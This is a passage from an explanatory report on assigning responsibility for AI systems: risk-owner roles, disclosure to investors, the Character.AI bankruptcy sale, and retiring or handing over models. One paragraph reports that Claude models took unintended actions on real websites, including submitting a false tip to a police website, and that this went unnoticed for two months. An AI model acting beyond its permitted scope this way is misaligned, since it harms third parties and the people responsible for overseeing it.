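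The argument for giving ownership of the risks to the head of research is that this person decides what the company builds and hears about problems first. If a separate safety department owned the risks, researchers could treat safety as that department's job, which is how Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think active responsibility fails. The argument against is that the head of research usually wants the model released, and people are poor judges of their own projects. The Code keeps the owner close to the work and the monitor away from it, which seems right as long as the monitor can act on a bad report.

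Commitment 8 doesn't guarantee the authority to stop a release. Measure 8.2 covers staff, money, information and computing power, but not this authority. Elsewhere, the Code requires signatories to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and to strengthen its safeguards if they aren't. This requirement binds the company, but it doesn't settle whether a chief risk officer who disagrees with the head of research can delay the release.

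### An assignment for lab A

In the invented case, Commitment 8 would not apply to lab A, whose model is below the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Bad advice about chest pain probably isn't a systemic risk either, so even a signatory could fulfil Commitment 8 without making anybody responsible for such advice. Lab A can still adopt the four responsibilities and extend them to ordinary harm. The middle column below follows the Code's checklist for larger companies, and the powers in the last column are invented additions.

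| Responsibility | Who has it at A | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board's risk committee | Can overturn a decision to release |
| Ownership | The head of research, with a release manager for each model | Decides on releases, and can publish a warning or take down a model's page |
| Support and monitoring | The chief risk officer | Can order tests, and can hold a release until the committee meets |
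| Assurance | The head of internal audit, with an outside reviewer | Can see all test results and messages about faults |

Suppose A is preparing to publish the weights. The release manager proposes to publish the general test results, and the chief risk officer asks what happens when people use the model for medicine. Testing it on fifty common emergencies would take three days. If the head of research refuses to wait, the chief risk officer can hold the release, and the committee has to decide whether to delay it for three days or publish the model without those tests. The committee might still choose wrongly, but there would be a record of who chose and why.

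The assignment has to continue after release, although A will then have much less control. If B writes that the original model generates advice to rest for people with crushing chest pain, the release manager repeats the test, puts a warning on the download page and writes to the users A knows about. The chief risk officer finds out whether A's other models have the same fault. Some months later, an auditor compares the date of B's message with the date of the warning. These duties take little work, and the warning would have reached B, who could have warned C on its own page.

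The four roles are a greater burden for a lab of thirty people than for one of three thousand. A small lab could use the Code's lighter version, but it should probably keep the rule about separation even though the Code doesn't require it. In a company with only a few executives, the head of finance may be a better monitor than the head of research, despite knowing less about models.

### A simpler assignment for hospital D

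D didn't train a model and has no research department to oversee, so it needs one owner, one checker and a committee that questions them both. The National Audit Office (2026), which audits public spending in the UK, suggests that an audit committee ask whether the organisation is clear about why it is using AI, what risks it must manage, and how it makes sure that it adopts AI responsibly.

The hospital doesn't need new software for its records. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* includes a workbook for risks, but allows an existing risk register instead if people can use it to track the risks, the measures against them and their owners. D's entry for the assistant could fit on one page, as in this invented example.

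| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of the emergency department |
| Deputy at night | The duty manager, who can switch the assistant off |
| Checker | The patient safety officer, who had no part in buying the assistant |
| Versions | C's assistant and B's model, with the date of the last change to each |
| Nightly reading | Every conversation that mentions chest pain, and ten others chosen at random |
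| Rule for switching off | One confirmed case in which the assistant told somebody with signs of a heart attack to wait |
| Rule for restarting | C has corrected the fault, and the owner and checker both agree |
| Answers to | The board's audit committee, every three months |

The line about reading determines whether D needs a realistic amount of staff time. Suppose 200 people use the assistant each night, five of them mention chest pain, and a nurse takes five minutes to read each conversation. Reading all 200 would take more than 16 hours. Reading the five takes 25 minutes, and adding the ten randomly chosen conversations brings the total to 75 minutes. The random ones matter because a search for "chest pain" misses patients who describe it in other words, such as by saying that an elephant is sitting on them.

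If D can't find 75 minutes, it can't honestly describe the assistant as supervised. D could turn the assistant off at night or pay C to do the reading. The worst choice would be to leave the line in the register and hope the nurse manages, because that would make them a moral crumple zone.

The night deputy is needed because the owner cannot exercise authority while asleep. D should also have the duty manager switch the assistant off once, as an exercise, on a quiet evening. The manager may find that only someone in another building has the password.

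### What companies tell their investors

Everyone in these assignments works for the organisation they are checking or sits on its board. Listed companies also have to explain themselves to investors. In the United States, they must describe material risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission and can be liable for misleading statements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

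In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these filings mention the kinds of harm that companies' AI systems go on to cause. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information, and looked for each incident's type in the company's filings from before and after the incident. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filings from both periods.

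A larger language model coded every incident, and a smaller one independently coded a tenth of them. Allmendinger and colleagues measured the models' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was 0.86 to 0.92 on who had provided a system, but only 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed it. On a sample of 100 incidents, the larger model also agreed closely with a human coder across all the labels (0.92). The lower scores for deployers fit the trouble D had drawing its map. It can be hard to tell who was using a system, even with the AI Act's definitions and many news reports.

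In 950 of the 1,901 incidents, or half, companies had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not disclose it in their next filing. They disclosed it both before and after in 845 cases, only after in 99, and only before in seven. Companies themselves reported just 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In one case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and no filing by its parent company, Alphabet, mentioned that type of risk. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that filings record the risks companies face but leave out much of the harm to other people.

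Disclosure also varied with the company's role. Companies had disclosed the risk type beforehand in 58% of incidents where they had only provided the system, 38% where they had both provided and deployed it, and 24% where they had only deployed it. One possible reason is that deployers rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss problems specific to AI. Another is that some providers are unusual. Eight companies, including Tesla and Alphabet, had disclosed the risk type beforehand in 54% of their incidents, while the other 137 had done so in 17%. The figures by role also depend on the deployer label, which was coded less reliably.

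Disclosure has improved quickly. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in company filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But an incident counts as disclosed even if the filing contains only a broad warning, and almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. If C were listed in New York, "our AI may produce inaccurate results" would probably count as disclosure of the chest-pain error, although neither C's board nor the patient would learn anything useful from it.

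The study has other limits. The databases depend on news coverage, so they miss incidents that drew little attention and contain too many involving large companies in English-speaking countries. The study excludes private companies, although OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The language models may have misread some documents. Allmendinger and colleagues also couldn't see what the incidents cost the companies. They therefore don't treat a risk missing from a company's filings as a breach of the law, because the company may properly omit an incident that cost it nothing.

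This last point limits what anyone can expect from investors. They can press an owner hard about harms that lead to lawsuits or recalls, but an owner who answers only to them has little reason to worry about harms that don't. Allmendinger and colleagues propose also requiring companies to disclose their effects on other people, or having public authorities fine companies for those effects so that investors begin to care. Hospital D may have no investors, which makes its audit committee more important.

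### Signs that an assignment is failing

An owner without power is the easiest failure to find, because somebody can ask when the owner last delayed a release. If the owner has never delayed one, the releases may all have been good, so the next question is who could have overruled the owner. Job titles are much weaker evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a criterion that a company should have an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, but it checks for this by looking in the company's written framework for a management role that gives advice and oversight. A company could meet that description with an officer who has no staff and learns about releases only after they are public.

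When people divide duties too neatly, the gaps are harder to notice because everyone can look busy. At C, one team might check B's medical text, another the emergency filter and a third the wording of the warnings. All three could finish their checklists without anyone testing how the finished assistant responds to "my chest hurts". CoSAI's rule of one accountable party per component can leave the same gap between organisations. Inside a company, it could arise from the Hourglass Model's separate owners for systems and algorithms, or from the successively smaller duties that the Code allows under each executive. The system's owner should therefore keep at least one indivisible job, testing the whole product as a patient would use it.

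Late reporting often means that information is not reaching the owner. Under the European Commission's Code, a signatory should send a first report on a serious incident within two days if its model led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. These deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that takes two months to notice can still report on time.

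Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, shows why detection needs a deadline as well. Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken actions on real websites that they should not have, with minimal impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026) describe a July case in which a model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

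The tip went to spam and would probably not have counted as a serious incident under the Code, but nobody could have known it was harmless until somebody found it. An owner can't set a deadline for noticing something unknown, but can decide how often people read the logs. If D reads its chest-pain conversations every morning, it should find an error within a day, whereas if it reads them once a quarter, dozens of patients could receive the same advice first.

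An assignment can also fail because people are afraid to use it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

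The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. A company has good reasons to protect some information, such as unfixed security flaws, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. A company can also apply such a rule more strictly to people who cause trouble. Either way, colleagues who don't know what is allowed may say less, and the owner of a model will then hear about fewer problems.

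The Code, which OpenAI has signed, would be of limited help here. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include open challenge to decisions, anonymous surveys showing that staff feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against people who publish information about systemic risks or give it to the competent authorities. A private conversation with an evaluator such as METR is neither of these kinds of disclosure. If somebody's job includes informing outsiders, the assignment should specify which outsiders, what that person may tell them without asking, and who decides unclear cases within a day or two. D would need such a rule too, so that a night nurse who finds a dangerous answer can send it to C without first wondering whether the contract allows it.

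## Handing over or retiring a model

The people responsible for a model eventually change jobs or lose interest, and companies close, but the model can keep running without them. Company C could keep selling its assistant for years after the last volunteer at project B has stopped answering email, and patients would not notice until the assistant gave bad advice. An assignment of stewardship therefore needs a succession rule, written while there are still people to carry it out.

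### Four ways a steward can leave

In a sale, a new owner takes over a working business. In an insolvency, the company can't pay its debts and a court supervises what happens to its property. A developer that withdraws a model from service stops running it but continues to exist. A model is abandoned when the people looking after it stop and nobody replaces them.

| Event | Weights | User data | Records | Duty to repair |
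|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | The buyer | The buyer, if the law and the users' terms allow it | The buyer, but only what the contract lists | The buyer from then on |
| Insolvency | The company until the court approves a sale | The same, often after a dispute | The same, with few staff left who understand them | The company while it operates, then whoever the court order names |
| Withdrawal | The developer | The developer, until it deletes them | The developer | The developer, for harm the model has already done |
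| Abandonment | Anyone with a copy | Whoever runs each copy | Former members' accounts and laptops | Nobody, unless a user takes it on |

The duty to repair is the part of a deal most likely to be left out, because buyers will pay for weights and users' data but not for that duty.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, the company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (2026) reports that the company warned the platform would shut down completely if no buyer came forward.

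On 2 December, Character.ai published the results of its auction in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, for the brand, the website and apps, the AI models, and users' accounts and chat histories. The deal excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. Disney bid $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. It does not get the app or the chats.

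The court had not approved either deal by 6 December. It will hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December to decide whether to approve them (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*).

Before the auction, 42 attorneys general had objected to the terms of Smirks and Pangs's opening bid. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) lists their reasons. The sale covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and some users had discussed self-harm or suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists. Character.AI's privacy policy had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The buyer would not have had to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data, and it could have passed on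 the chats without telling anyone. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado joins multistate legal fight to protect genetic information in 23andMe bankruptcy* describes a similar argument that states made when the DNA-testing company tried to sell its customers' genetic data.

The contract for the opening bid supports much of the objection. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) found that Character.AI's assurances about users' consent and age checks would expire when the sale closed. The contract also depended on a court order that would transfer the chats without further consent and free the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. These terms may have changed at the auction.

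Character.AI replies that it is not selling data to a data buyer, and that the chats are moving so that people can keep their accounts and characters. This is reasonable, since many users would be upset to lose years of conversations, and closing the platform would have taken those away too. Leaving out the minors' accounts also answers much of the objection. But the company knows only the age a user gave or its checks detected, so the accounts of some children who registered as adults will probably be moved too.

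Deleting a child's chats doesn't remove what a model learned from them. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, wants the court to establish how Character.AI built its models before anyone buys them. Jones cites a 2022 case in which WW International and its Kurbo programme had to destroy any models built from personal information they had collected from children under 13. Destroying Character.AI's models would be drastic, because they are much of what the buyer is paying for. It would be justified only if the company's records show that it trained them on data it had no right to use, so the court has good reason to take the time to examine those records.

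Smirks and Pangs says it is honoured to become the "next steward" of Character.AI. A steward has to answer to somebody, and under the opening contract the firm would have owed users very little explanation. The court has added some accountability. It approved the opening bid only on condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer, which was the investment firm Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). It also ordered an independent privacy expert to report before any assets change hands, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The court will have much less influence over the platform once the sale closes, so it should put any duty it wants the buyer to have in the order approving the sale.

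That order should treat debts for past harm separately from the duty to repair faults. There is a case for freeing the buyer from the debts, because a buyer that had to pay for everything Character.AI ever did would offer less or withdraw, leaving less money for people with claims against the company. That argument doesn't apply to faults that are still in the product. The attorneys general say bidders received information about safety failures that the court, the states and users have not seen. A buyer that knows about a fault and controls the model should have to correct it, whoever caused it.

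The limits on minors' use need the same treatment, because Character.AI adopted them voluntarily and the states warned in October that a purchaser could reverse them.

### When a developer retires its own model

Developers retire models mainly to save money. In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models.

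In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. When it retires a model, it also interviews the model and writes a report on it. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In its documentation, Anthropic has promised developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model.

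OpenAI gives developers a shutdown date and usually suggests a replacement, but it has given ChatGPT app users less warning. In August 2025 it removed GPT-4o from the app on the day it launched GPT-5, then restored it within days because users complained. It withdrew GPT-4o from the app again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights went beyond anything at other labs, but noted that people still needed a practical way to keep using old models.

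If C had built its assistant on one of these companies' models, it would need more than two weeks to run all its descriptions of chest pain through the replacement, rewrite instructions that no longer worked, and give D time to check the result. C would need to test the suggested replacement because it could be worse at recognising one kind of heart attack even if it were better at almost everything else. Sixty days might be enough if C had its tests ready.

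Keeping the weights does little for C during those weeks, but it could matter a great deal to an injured patient, who may sue years later. The model may have been retired long before then, and an expert who wants to repeat the conversation will need the same weights, as well as C's instructions and filters from that night.

Anthropic's promise holds only while the company exists. This matters because, as Character.AI shows, a company's models are most likely to change hands or disappear when the company fails. A developer could guard against this by depositing a copy of a model with an archive or a university, under rules about who may access it. The archive would have to protect the weights from theft, so this arrangement would suit a medical model much better than one that can attack computer networks.

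### Models that nobody can retire

Lab A and project B can't withdraw their models. If B's volunteers stop work, C's copy will still give the same answers. This is partly an advantage for a hospital, since no supplier can force it to replace a model that works well, but it also means nobody can force the hospital to replace a bad one.

An abandoned model can also seem more reliable than it is. If B's page shows no new fault reports for a year, the model may be working well, or nobody may be reading the reports. A visitor can't tell which unless B has put a date on the page.

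It is usually better for B to leave the model's page up, with the date support ended at the top, and disable downloads of any version it knows to be dangerous. Some volunteers will understandably want to delete everything when they leave, but deleting the page removes warnings that C and other existing users may need, as well as stopping new downloads.

### A handover procedure

The same five steps can serve a company or a volunteer project:

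1. **Successor.** Find a person or organisation that agrees in writing to take over and has the staff and money to do it. If nobody agrees, announce that there is no successor.
2. **Records.** Hand over every published version of the weights, the training text or a description of it, all test results, any open fault reports, and control of the download page. Tell people before passing on their contact details.
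3. **Notice.** Write to every known integrator and deployer, list the known faults, and ask them to tell their own customers.
4. **End of support.** Set a date, and answer fault reports until then. The successor starts on the same day.
5. **Later harm.** Leave an address where injured people and investigators can ask questions. It should belong to an institution, because individuals move house and change email accounts.

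The last contact address for a model should keep working for as long as people can bring claims, which can be up to 25 years under the EU Product Liability Directive.

In the invented case, suppose both of B's release leads want to quit. On 1 March they announce that support will end on 30 April, giving the 60 days' notice that B's governance clause requires of a departing lead. They write to C, which has registered for warnings, and C tells D.

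An association of hospitals would be a better successor than C if it could employ somebody to do the work. C is the obvious choice because it has money and knows how patients use the model, but it would have a conflict of interest, since the steward of the public version must publish warnings about a component of C's own product. C could instead contribute to the association's costs. If the association declines, C should at least become the steward of its own copy. D would then change its register to show that C looks after the medical version as well as the assistant.

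Suppose C decides to replace the model and needs four months to test another one. It would finish around the end of June, two months after B's support ends. During those two months, C itself has to read fault reports and test the old model. It could also send everyone who mentions chest pain to the emergency number without letting the model answer. If C can do neither, it should switch the assistant off on 30 April.

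If B's training text includes real patients' messages, B may have no right to give them to a successor, whatever the successor intends to do with them. B's volunteers would then face a smaller version of the dispute over Character.AI's chats. They could leave out the messages and hand over the test results and a description of the text.

### Does B owe anything beyond notice?

Many volunteers would say that even giving notice is a courtesy. C chose to build a business on their free model without paying anyone to maintain it, though it could have hired one of them or trained its own engineers to do so before it started selling the assistant. If publishing a model created a duty that lasted as long as anyone used it, a volunteer could never leave.

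B's volunteers, however, accepted some duties when they called the model medical, and they know things about it that nobody else does. Suppose they have noticed that the model often misses heart attacks in people with diabetes, whose symptoms can be unusual, but have never written this down. An accurate notice that the project is "no longer maintained" would still leave C to discover the problem from its patients. Writing down the fault would take B ten minutes, while C might need weeks to find it, so B is easily the least-cost avoider.

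This argument gives B a convincing reason to share what it knows, but a much weaker reason to do further work on the model. B should disclose the faults it has found and hand over its records to a suitable successor. It doesn't owe C another round of fine-tuning, even if the volunteers could do it better than C's engineers. C earns money from the model and can pay for repairs, or stop selling the assistant.

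The case is harder if someone writes to a former release lead, a year after the lead left, about a patient whom the model told to wait. The lead no longer has a role in the project, but may be the only person who has heard about the fault and still has the password to the page. Forwarding the message and adding a warning to the page would take a few minutes and could prevent another injury, so the lead should do both. A lead who doesn't want even this duty should give the password to someone else before leaving.
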